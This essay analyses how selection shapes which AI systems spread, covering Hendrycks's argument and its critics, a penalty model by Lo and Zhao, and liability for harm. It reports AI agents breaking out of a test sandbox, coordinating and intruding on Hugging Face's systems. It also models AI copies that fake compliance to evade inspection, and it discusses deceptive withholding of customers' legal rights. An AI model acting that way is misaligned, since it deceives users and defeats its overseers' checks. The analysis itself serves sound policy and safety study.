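# Shaping what gets copied: liability, licensing, replication limits and compute rules for AI systems

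## What is the selection environment of AI systems, and who shapes it now?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software, which spreads by copying. When companies find an AI system useful, they run more copies of it, investors pay for a successor, and rivals imitate it. A system that disappoints its customers loses them, and its owner eventually switches it off. Over several years, this sorting changes which kinds of AI system are common, whether or not anyone planned the result. The *selection environment* is everything that affects this sorting, including customers, developers, laws, and available hardware. A type of system has high *fitness* if it leaves more successors or running copies than its rivals do, even if it is bad software.

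Most work on AI safety concerns the goals and behaviour of a particular system. Another group of rules aims to influence selection, meaning which systems get copied. These rules include legal liability for what AI systems do, licences to deploy them, limits on systems copying themselves, and rules on access to money and to *compute*, the computing power needed to train and run them. Whether such rules can work depends on how selection happens and who does the selecting now.

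Suppose two vendors sell customer-service agents to telephone companies. An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools (here the customer database and the billing system) to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Both agents are instructed to talk callers out of cancelling their contracts and to respect consumer law. One tells every caller about the legal right to withdraw within fourteen days. The other learned in training to mention this right only if the caller asks, so it keeps more customers. The manager who renews the vendors' contracts sees a retention figure and a price, and has no particular reason to read transcripts.

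Suppose the two agents' businesses start out equal, and the rule-bending agent's grows by half each year while the scrupulous agent's stays the same size. The rule-bender then accounts for 60 per cent of the running copies after one year, 69 per cent after two and 77 per cent after three. This happens even though neither agent has changed its behaviour and nobody at the vendor or the telephone company asked for rule-bending.

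### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions a population must meet to evolve by natural selection. His 1970 version, as given in *The Selfish Machine?* by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, has three: individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour; different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness is heritable, so parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. In 1985 Lewontin restated the conditions more abstractly as variation, heredity and differential fitness. Because neither version mentions genes, people have applied them to languages, firms and now AI. The fullest application to AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

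AI agents can vary in their goals, in how they model the world and in how well they plan, and users add more variation when they adapt a general model to their own tasks. In the telephone case, the relevant variation is a single habit of speech.

Inheritance takes more forms in AI than in animals. Copying a model's files reproduces it exactly. A developer can also train an existing model further, or a competitor can imitate its behaviour. Even when a laboratory trains a model from scratch, it usually reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks calls the condition "retention" and requires only that each version resemble the one before it. He gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design now spreads through its rival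 as well. An *AI lineage* is a group of AI systems linked by descent, through copying, further training or imitation. If the scrupulous vendor trains its next agent on its competitor's transcripts, that agent joins the rule-bender's lineage.

Unequal reproduction means that some variants end up with more copies than others. Sales, renewals, downloads and research budgets all produce such differences.

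Behind the three conditions stands the Price equation, an accounting identity for how the average of a trait changes in a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait (1 for an agent that bends rules, 0 for one that does not), w is the number of copies a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between a system and its successors. In the telephone case, w is 1.5 for the rule-bender and 1 for the other agent. The covariance is 0.125 and w̄ is 1.25, so the share of rule-benders rises by 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. The second term is zero because the copies are exact. It stops being zero once a developer retrains the next version to mention the right of withdrawal. The share of rule-benders can therefore fall either because they leave fewer copies or because their successors differ from them. Much of the argument over AI evolution is about how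 much developers correct by retraining.

Lewontin's three conditions for evolution are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich observe that many ordinary markets meet them, with products in place of organisms and consumers doing the selecting. There is agreement that AI systems evolve in this minimal sense, but disagreement about what they evolve towards.

### Why making some systems safe might not be enough

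Hendrycks's argument has two premises. The first is that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a thing propagate, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb to the tip of a grass blade, where a grazing animal will swallow both, but the fluke doesn't intend to harm the ant. The second premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures through which people would otherwise decide what AI systems are like. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

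To illustrate the second premise, Hendrycks tells a story he labels speculative. Companies give their agents broad goals and side-constraints. Most write "don't break the law", while a few less responsible ones write, in effect, "don't get caught breaking the law". The loosely constrained agents generally do better because they can do everything the strict agents can, and can also break a rule when that pays. Their best available result is therefore never worse, as long as the expected fine stays below the expected gain. How heavy a penalty must be to reverse this advantage depends on growth rates and on how often enforcement succeeds. Meanwhile, after months without needing to correct the agents, managers stop checking their output because checking costs money. They give the agents control of bank accounts, and later the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to delegate this much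 lose business to competitors that do.

This leads to the most important claim for regulation, which is that even if some developers build AI systems that put human interests first, others will build less considerate systems that displace them. The growth figures from the telephone case give an idea of the speed. If nine in ten agents are scrupulous at the start and the rule-benders keep their advantage of 1.5 to 1, the rule-benders are in the majority after six years. The careful developers lose share because the rule-benders' products grow faster. Making their own agents more honest would not change that, but a rule that changed the growth rates would.

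Hendrycks's argument has two weaknesses. His evidence that competition is already eroding safety is a history of methods, from IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whose rules people could read, to AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself, to large language models with abilities that surprised their makers. That history documents a loss of transparency, but it includes no count of harms. He also defines selfishness too broadly. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, but a combine harvester would also meet that standard. Such a broad definition makes his conclusion easier to reach but less alarming.

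Boudry and Friederich make the more damaging objection that Lewontin's conditions can be met no matter who or what does the selecting. A breeder who picks the gentlest puppy of each litter meets them as fully as a drought does. But the tendency towards selfishness, on which Hendrycks's first premise relies, comes from blind selection, where nobody picks. In their view, Hendrycks establishes that AI systems evolve in a wide sense that covers both kinds of selection, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Hendrycks did notice the distinction between natural and artificial selection, but set it aside in an appendix as having little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial for predicting what AI systems will be like.

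### Four places where a rule can touch copying

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous if the pressures on it come from sources such as consumer demand for safety, strict regulation and liability law. Aviation is one of their examples. Both they and Hendrycks therefore treat law as part of the selection environment. Hendrycks wants law to counter a drift towards harmful systems, while his critics see it as one reason the drift need not occur.

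The four main kinds of rule in this area each affect copying at a different stage. In the table, the *developer* trains the model and the *deployer* uses it in a product or business. *Self-replication* means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without a person doing it.

| Kind of rule | Where it touches copying | What it does to the rule-bending telephone agent | Who has to obey |
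|---|---|---|---|
| Liability: a duty to pay for harm | After the harm, when somebody decides whether to renew, expand or fund a successor | Damages eat into the revenue from the customers it kept | A developer or deployer within reach of a court |
| Deployment licence: official permission before anyone may offer or use a system | Before the first commercial copy | Keeps it off the market, if the examiners think to test for the omission | The firm that applies |
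| Replication limits: bans or caps on self-replication | At the act of copying | Nothing, since people do all the copying | Developers and deployers, who must build and guard their systems accordingly |
| Compute and resource rules: conditions on chips, cloud accounts and money | At the supply of what each new copy needs in order to run | Little, unless somebody has already flagged the vendor | Cloud companies, owners of hardware, banks |

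Liability makes each copy of a harmful type less profitable, so fewer copies are made. Refusing a licence reduces the number of lawful copies to zero. Both also push developers to change the next version, so they act on both terms of the Price equation. Replication limits and compute rules don't matter in the telephone case, but they do where systems might multiply without a vendor, a sales department or a manager who decides on renewal. Whether that is a present danger, a future one or a fantasy has been disputed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) since April 2026.

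### Bred or feral?

In a paper on "evolvable AI", the virus-evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI pioneer Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry describe AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich had already made nearly the same distinction, using the words "domesticated" and "feral". *Breeding* therefore means that people choose which systems to copy, while *feral evolution* means that systems spread without that choice.

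We know fairly well from small experiments what feral evolution does. In a program called Tierra, tiny pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time without a set goal. Over many generations, they produce parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. Boudry recounts these results from the PNAS paper in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and does not contest them. Nobody in the dispute thinks it would be wise to release such a process among capable AI systems.

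Biologists usually test for domestication by asking who controls reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AI is firmly domesticated by that test. People at OpenAI decided what to build, keep and release; GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing against other models in the wild. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, lists the selectors as designers, programmers, consumers and regulators, and thinks they mostly want the opposite of selfishness. When a chatbot encourages a suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, its maker hurries to retrain it. People have selected dogs in a similar way, for generations killing those that attack humans or keeping them from breeding, and most dogs are friendly.

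According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the Hungarian and Belgian authors accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. They doubt that it will last, and their best reason is the trait under selection. Farmers bred animals for milk, wool and coat colour, none of which affects the farmer's ability to control them. Developers breed AI systems for cognitive capacity, which a system would need in order to deceive people or get round their controls. A diagram accompanying *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts selection on traits unrelated to controllability, which leaves control intact, with selection for benchmark performance, which may erode it.

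Boudry answers with the example of chess programs. Programmers have selected them for strength over decades, and they now beat every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to switch off than before. This shows that playing strength alone brings no wish to dominate. The example seems weak as a reply about controllability, because a chess program can act only on a chessboard, and its skill has never had any bearing on whether people can switch it off. An agent with a browser, a payment card and access to its own server can act on much more, including the machine it runs on. Experiments on such agents are needed to find out whether greater capability makes them harder to control.

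 The chess example is therefore poor evidence about control, whatever it proves about motives.

A second dispute is over whether AI systems are still being domesticated when many different people select them. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it. Hobbyists, platforms and criminals then do their own selecting. In passages that Boudry quotes, the PNAS authors say that this resembles ecology more than husbandry. They point out that a firm may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement or for slipping past filters. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one nasty type. He has the stronger argument about the label, since a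 criminal who picks the model that writes the best fraudulent letters is breeding it. But the label settles little about harm. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and that an army that selects AI systems for lethality has domesticated them too.

The same disagreement arises over the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite themselves. It takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, tests that version on programming tasks and keeps it if it does something useful. The PNAS paper describes such methods as moving gradually towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, and that the scores largely determine which agents are used to produce new versions. He is right that humans set the criterion, but the scores measure only a narrow part of what an agent does,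 and selecting a high-scoring agent also carries forward its other behaviours.

Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which people favour some animals over others without aiming at the traits that result. Boudry and Friederich mention the category in passing, and it fits the telephone case. The agent is domesticated because the manager picks it, but she picks it for its retention figure and unintentionally spreads the concealment that produced that figure. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, may have a similar history in real systems. Boudry rightly lists it among the signs that AI is domesticated, but probably few customers set out to buy a system that flatters them.

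Unconscious selection also weakens one of Boudry's later arguments. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That is plausible for a model that invents a lie in a laboratory test, where discovery leads to retraining. But it fails for a product whose renewals depend on figures that deception improves. Such a product can spread without any drive for dominance if buyers judge it by the wrong number, as in the telephone case.

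Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote the original paper, answered Boudry in July 2026. Their *Reply to Boudry* argues that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a fault that appears once in a million conversations has about a one per cent chance of showing up in a test of ten thousand, but it would appear about ten times a day in a system that handles ten million conversations daily. Boudry counters that breeders always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But breeding also caused accidents. Boudry's own paper with Friederich describes potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A faulty potato variety also takes time to spread beyond one field, whereas a software vendor can install the same fault for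 all its customers in an afternoon.

They disagree most about how near feral evolution is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They concede that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but they think evolution could start from it. A reader commenting on Boudry's answer argues that the boundary between domesticated and feral ended in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents did act against their owner's wishes, but disobeying is not the same as reproducing, and the reader describes their footholds as short-lived. A feral lineage would need copies that survive their owner's attempt to remove them and go on to make more copies.

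Boudry concedes it is plausible that some AI systems will go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, and like his opponents he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects the outcome to resemble the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, damaging but survivable, with obedient AI systems tracking down the feral ones. His opponents appeal to the precautionary principle and want regulation now. He distrusts that principle because, by his reckoning, its use against nuclear power caused tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution, and the ban on Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, led to tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness.

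### Whom a rule can reach

A regulator acting on the distinction between breeding and feral evolution would need a way to tell where a given system stands. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) propose looking for a working evolutionary loop in the whole arrangement around a model. They would check whether the system can start new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one instance to the next, what makes them vary, what rewards some variants over others, and whether the system has access to browsers, cloud resources or robots. They would also have developers of high-impact agents keep records of descent for all of these parts. The checks are sensible, and they would catch an agent that rewrites its own instructions, which a test of the underlying model alone could miss. Rana and Singh do not specify how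 much of each property is too much. Their firmest thresholds are outright bans, including those on agents that acquire cloud computing on their own and on unsupervised self-deployment.

As long as people choose which AI systems get copied, someone pays to run each copy and wants to avoid fines, so rules can work through firms. If a telephone company's AI agent breaks the rules, a customer can sue the company, the company can sue its vendor, and an agency can withdraw a licence. These measures work if they make rule-bending less profitable for the people who decide what to copy next, even if nobody understands how the agent works internally.

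Open-weight models weaken this arrangement but do not end it. People or firms still run the copies, and courts can still find many of these operators. However, the developer can no longer recall the weights it published, and penalizing it afterwards does not remove the existing copies.

Liability requires a defendant with money and licensing requires an applicant, but an AI system that spreads by itself may have neither. A ban on self-replication binds the people who might release such a system, but not the system once it is released. Compute rules still have some effect because every machine has an owner, though the owner of a hijacked server may not know what is running on it. A firm that pays damages may well retrain its agent, whereas a self-spreading population that loses nine-tenths of its copies to a clean-up regrows from the rest. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that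 any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour the variants best able to escape it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, and therefore wants all AI reproduction under central human control.

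## How large must a penalty be to change which AI systems spread?

In April 2023, shortly after Hendrycks published his argument, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that it had no formal model. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and that somebody ought to build one here because the future of the world is at stake. He wanted the model to include two simple facts. The first is that people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AI will evolve to please, at least for a while. The second is that people can give an AI system the sort of contract an employer gives an employee, with rewards tied to results, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

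*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), by K. D. Harris, models AI systems that design their successors as a walk through an infinite tree of possible programs, with people controlling what counts as fitness. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated 18 November 2026, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao work out how heavy a penalty must be before it changes which systems spread. Both work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Lo is a financial economist. They find that a penalty can be too strong as well as too weak.

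### Four responses to a penalty

In the model, each copy of an AI system earns resources that it uses to make new copies in the next round of training and deployment. A round lasts between three months and a year. A copy is self-directed if it puts all its resources into replication, rather than giving up part of them to provide a service to people. Inspectors try to identify self-directed copies and cut them back by limiting deployment, withholding compute or refusing further training. A fine that shrinks a vendor's budget for new copies would have the same effect. The *replication penalty*, π, is the fraction of its copies that a system loses to enforcement.

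Lo and Zhao compare four heritable types. A type's growth factor is the number of copies it has in the next round for each copy it has now.

| Type | Behaviour | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts everything into replication and does nothing to avoid the penalty | m[1 − (1 − ε)π] |
| Compliant | Provides the service that the rule is meant to secure | m(1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Compliant in appearance | Remains self-directed but passes inspection | m(1 − c_D) |
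| Copied outside controlled channels | Replicates where the inspectors have no power | m(1 − c_E) |

m is the number of copies that a self-directed copy would leave if nobody penalized it. The cost of compliance, c, is the share of that growth a copy gives up by helping people. The error rate, ε, is the probability that inspectors misjudge a copy. Lo and Zhao assume the same rate in both directions, so when ε is 0.10, inspectors miss one in ten self-directed copies and wrongly penalize one in ten compliant copies. c_D is the growth lost by keeping up a compliant appearance, and c_E is the growth lost by copying outside controlled channels. AI systems don't need intentions for this to apply, because a type is just a pattern of behaviour that copies inherit, and the type with the highest growth factor eventually outnumbers the rest.

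If inspectors never made mistakes and nobody could evade them, a self-directed copy would keep 1 − π of its growth and a compliant one would keep 1 − c. Compliant copies would then spread faster whenever the penalty, π, exceeded c, the fraction of growth lost by complying.

### Too weak and too strong

With mistakes, compliance outgrows open self-direction when

(1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − (1 − ε)π

Multiplying out both sides and collecting the terms in π gives π(1 − 2ε + cε) > c, so the penalty must satisfy

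π > c/(1 − 2ε + cε)

Errors raise this lower bound because some offenders escape and some compliant copies suffer in their place.

Compliance must also outgrow the two ways of avoiding the penalty. It beats a compliant appearance when (1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − c_D, which rearranges to επ(1 − c) < c_D − c. The comparison with unauthorized copying is the same with c_E in place of c_D, and compliance has to win both, so the cheaper form of evasion sets the limit:

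π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c)/(ε(1 − c))

The upper bound exists because only compliant and openly self-directed copies still face the inspectors' mistakes. Each increase in the penalty makes a false accusation more harmful to compliant copies, while evasive copies never incur it. Past some point, being honest and occasionally wrongly punished reduces growth more than evasion does. Lo and Zhao's Proposition 7 shows that genuine compliance wins only when the penalty is between the lower and upper bounds, and that no penalty works if the lower bound is above the upper one.

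In their example, compliance costs 10 per cent of growth, inspectors err 10 per cent of the time, a compliant appearance costs 15 per cent and unauthorized copying costs 20 per cent. The lower bound is 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123, and the upper bound is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. They calculate the growth factors, as a share of m, at three penalties:

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
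|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Compliant in appearance | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Copied outside controlled channels | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Compliant in appearance |

The penalty of 0.9 would appear to work at first. The openly self-directed type would nearly vanish within a few rounds, since compliant copies grow more than four times as fast. The type that only looks compliant gains on the compliant type by less than 4 per cent a round, so its numbers relative to the compliant type would take about 19 rounds to double, or somewhere between five and nineteen years. Inspectors would record nothing unusual in that time because the copies that replace the compliant ones all pass inspection.

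The same formulas apply to the telephone agents, where the rule-bending agent grew by half each year and the scrupulous one did not grow. Being scrupulous reduces the growth factor by a third, from 1.5 to 1. To reverse the rule-bending agent's advantage, the penalty would have to exceed 0.33 with perfect inspectors and 0.40 with inspectors who have a 10 per cent error rate. But if the vendor could make its agent merely look compliant by giving up 5 per cent of its growth, no penalty would favour the scrupulous agent. In this model, the upper bound on the penalty is negative whenever faking compliance reduces growth less than complying does, so no penalty, however severe, can make such a rule work.

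A large enough advantage from breaking the rule can also defeat a penalty, even if no copy evades inspection. With a 10 per cent error rate, even a penalty of 1, which removes every copy that inspectors flag, leaves one in ten rule-breakers and nine in ten compliant copies. Rule-breaking copies therefore still spread faster than compliant ones if they multiply more than nine times as fast before removal. In a companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) cite the equivalent problem in training, where a large enough reward for finishing a task can outweigh any finite penalty for breaking a rule on the way. They add that an outright prohibition built into the agent avoids this, but is harmful if the prohibition is mistaken.

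### What widens the window

Lo and Zhao work through only one example, but their formulas also show which changes help most. Each row below changes one number in their example and keeps the others the same. These calculations are not theirs.

| Change to the example | Lowest penalty that works | Highest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.556 |
| Inspection errors fall from 10 to 5 per cent | 0.110 | No upper limit |
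| Inspection errors rise to 20 per cent | 0.161 | 0.278 |
| Inspection errors rise to 30 per cent | None works | None works |
| Cost of a compliant appearance rises from 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.123 | No upper limit |
| Cost of unauthorized copying falls from 0.20 to 0.11 | None works | None works |

The window closes when the error rate reaches about 27 per cent, where both bounds equal roughly 0.21. If the growth lost by faking compliance rises to 0.20, the upper bound rises to 1.11. Since a penalty cannot exceed 1, even the harshest one then favours compliance, but only narrowly, with the compliant type keeping 0.81 of its growth and the evasive types 0.80.

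Penalties therefore depend on better inspection and stronger barriers to unauthorized copying, which widen the range of fines that work. A legislature that only raises fines leaves that range unchanged and may exceed its upper limit. Both forms of evasion need attention. In the original example, making unauthorized copying harder achieves nothing by itself because faking compliance is already easier. Once inspectors become harder to fool, unauthorized copying sets the upper limit.

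The formulas assume that inspectors miss offenders at the same rate as they wrongly accuse compliant systems, but inspectors can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, depending on how much proof they require. If the formulas use a separate rate for each error, the upper bound depends only on false accusations. For example, if inspectors miss 40 per cent of self-directed copies but wrongly penalize only 2 per cent of compliant ones, the lower bound rises to about 0.17 and the upper bound disappears. A high standard of proof is therefore worth having when penalties are severe, even if many offenders go free, at least as long as the remaining offenders are openly self-directed and not disguised.

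The ceiling also depends on the assumption that inspectors never see through a disguise. If they did so one time in ten, as often as they wrongly accuse a compliant copy, the penalty would reduce both types' growth equally, and the disguised type would never overtake the compliant one. Excessive penalties are therefore a danger only when inspections penalize compliant systems more often than disguised ones. How often real tests do this is an empirical question that the model leaves open.

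### What happens when restrictions end

A government may repeal a rule, or AI systems may come to replicate without needing permission. Lo and Zhao call the end of human control over replication "decoupling". Under their Proposition 8, earlier penalties affect how many copies of each type exist at decoupling, but not which type grows fastest afterwards. That depends on whatever advantages people still give to helpful systems.

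Helpful copies that get nothing in return from people spread more slowly than self-directed ones. If helping reduces the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed copies by 5 per cent each round, the ratio falls to less than 8 per cent of its starting value over the 50 rounds in a human generation (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). If rounds last about half a year, the ratio halves roughly every seven years.

A rule could have a lasting effect if it removed the self-directed type altogether, because selection can only act on types that exist. The population would then settle at the least helpful type remaining. Lo and Zhao note that a mutation could introduce an even less helpful type. Removal seems to offer weak protection for software, since any developer can produce a new variant by further training.

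If the penalties were too strong and disguised copies won, lifting the restrictions changes no system's behaviour, because the population was already self-directed and had only looked compliant. Lo and Zhao compare this to the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates while weak and stops once it is strong. In their version, however, no system plans anything or changes its conduct.

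Helpful behaviour can also erode slowly enough after a penalty is removed to mislead people. Lo and Zhao simulated populations that had spent 40 rounds under a penalty of 0.3 and a small reward for helpfulness, then removed both. People in the simulation continued to favour helpful systems when repairing failures. During the first human generation (50 rounds), the average share of helpful behaviour stayed at or above 0.87 in all three cases. The long-run shares were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38, but populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come near them. Someone checking ten years after deregulation would find mostly helpful systems and might conclude that the rules had never been necessary.

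Brennan and colleagues find a related pattern in a single agent that learns from experience. The amount of task-only training needed to reverse the agent's disposition grows in proportion to how long it has practiced in an environment that rewards good conduct. But violations can appear well before its general disposition changes, and an agent with a finite memory loses the protection sooner. They studied an idealized learner that counts past rewards and also ran experiments on small neural networks, so the result suggests what to look for in commercial models but doesn't establish that the pattern occurs there.

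### Dependence on people as insurance

Since penalties lose their effect when they end, Lo and Zhao spend most of their paper on whether selection could favour helpful behaviour without them. Their answer relies on an effect best seen in an example from the companion paper. Suppose that in 80 per cent of rounds only copies that complete their task leave successors, and in the other 20 per cent only copies that observe a rule instead do. All copies face the same conditions in a given round. A copy that always does the task has the best individual odds of success, at 80 per cent, but a lineage of only such copies dies out the first time the conditions favour the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80 per cent of its copies doing the task and 20 per cent observing the rule, although each copy in it succeeds only 68 per cent of the time on average.

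AI systems of the same lineage face shared conditions of this kind because they run on the same weights and often the same infrastructure. A fault or a power failure can stop all of them at once, and people currently do much of the work of restoring them. If people first restore the systems that have been helpful, those copies can carry on the lineage after a failure, even though they multiply more slowly in normal rounds.

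When people offer only repairs and no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Here p is the probability of a shared failure in any round, and c is again the cost of helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how selective they are. The ratio h_A/h_H compares what the lineage can restore by itself with what people can restore for it. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the repairs that self-directed copies receive anyway, and the third the repairs for which the lineage needs nobody. The formula applies only when s is above one half. If people restore everything without distinction, selection favours no helpfulness at all, however dependent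 the systems are.

With failures in 2 per cent of rounds and a cost of 10 per cent, the formula gives a helpful share of 20 per cent if people are perfectly selective and the lineage depends on them fully. The share falls to zero once the lineage can do about a fifth as much restoration as people can. Even if the lineage cannot restore itself at all, the share is zero unless selectivity, s, is above roughly 0.86. Repairs alone therefore produce a modest amount of helpfulness that is easily lost.

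Rewards in normal times do better. If B is the reward, as a fraction of a copy's ordinary growth, selection favours complete helpfulness whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. If people are right nine times in ten (s = 0.9) and c is 10 per cent, the reward must be at least an eighth of ordinary growth. These rewards are the closest the model comes to Cowen's contracts. They look more dependable than penalties partly because Lo and Zhao assume that a system which fools the inspectors cannot fool the people who later hand out repairs and rewards. If the same disguise worked on both, disguised systems would receive rewards too.

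Selection can also undermine the arrangement. A lineage that can build its own capacity for repair with few resources does better by building it than by continuing to earn repairs from people, and in the model the switch is abrupt. If human repair capacity is fixed, a growing AI population may also leave too little of it per system to matter. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but people who never check also benefit, so checking may die out.

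People's power to impose penalties can decline in a similar way. Lo and Zhao assume that people can penalize AI systems only to the extent that they can manage without them, and that staying independent reduces people's reproduction in every generation except those in which AI fails. When failures are rarer, selection among people preserves less independence. In one example, independence reduces people's reproduction by 30 per cent, full independence would permit a penalty of 0.5, and compliance reduces AI systems' reproduction by 20 per cent. People then keep enough independence if AI fails in 1 per cent of rounds and a human generation lasts at least 13 rounds. If AI fails in only 0.2 per cent of rounds, a generation must last at least 64. The direction of the effect is plausible, since people who never need a skill tend to lose it. But human genes or family traditions are an unlikely mechanism,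 because budgets and training programmes decide whether a regulator can still do its work without AI.

AI systems may also be helpful, but not helpful enough. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) recommends measuring what makes AI lineages reproduce separately from what is good for people, because selection can increase AI reproduction while harming people. Lo and Zhao do this with a separate equation for human population growth, in which helpful AI activity adds to growth and self-directed activity subtracts from it. In their model, AI growth can favour a share of helpful activity that is above zero but too small for people to survive as AI becomes abundant. In one of the three simulated populations that looked helpful after deregulation, that share was heading for 0.20, below the third that people needed.

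### How far the figures can be trusted

A reader can check the bounds on the penalty by hand with a few lines of algebra. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model and to derive several of its results, then reviewed the work themselves. The draft is new, so others have had little time to criticize it, and the longer proofs deserve more caution than the bounds.

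The parameters are a bigger problem, because nobody has measured them. The values in the example are illustrations, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They know of no record of past failures that could be used to estimate how often an entire lineage would stop and need restoration. In an appendix, they draw 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose, with people offering repairs but no rewards. Selection favours enough helpfulness for human survival in 2.4 per cent of the combinations. Adding a reward of 20 per cent raises that to 36.4 per cent, and relaxing four of the original ranges together raises it to 99.7 per cent. Lo and Zhao say these figures are not real-world probabilities, but the figures do show that the answer depends almost entirely on quantities that remain unknown.

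The penalty model also treats inspection errors as independent for each copy. In practice, inspectors are likely to examine a model once and apply the verdict to all its copies. A compliant lineage would then suffer no penalty in most rounds and the full penalty in a few. Large occasional losses hurt compound growth more than small regular ones with the same average, which is also why insurance is valuable elsewhere in the paper. If the verdict on a lineage is drawn anew each round, the upper bound in Lo and Zhao's example falls from 0.556 to about 0.44, and a penalty of 1 wipes out a compliant lineage the first time inspectors misjudge it. Raising the cost of a compliant appearance to 0.20 lifts the bound only to about 0.69, so it no longer makes every penalty safe. Penalties that remove all copies would need to allow an appeal before they took effect.

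Finally, the model contains no firms, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the organizations that develop and deploy AI may change how selection works. In the model, a penalty can act only by reducing the copies of one type so that another gradually overtakes it. A company that expects the penalty can retrain its whole product before anyone imposes it, so compliance could spread in months rather than the decades the growth factors imply. But it could make the product merely appear compliant just as quickly, if that were cheaper. Its choice depends on who has to pay when the product causes harm.

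## Who is legally responsible when an AI agent causes harm on its own?

An AI agent owns nothing, so a court cannot usefully order it to pay. When an agent does damage that nobody asked for, the victim has to find a person or company whose conduct the law can connect to the damage, such as training the agent carelessly, selling it with a defect or setting it running. In the best-documented case so far, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

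### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was an internal research model. In the test, ExploitGym, agents attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It meant each agent to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for anything that might help.

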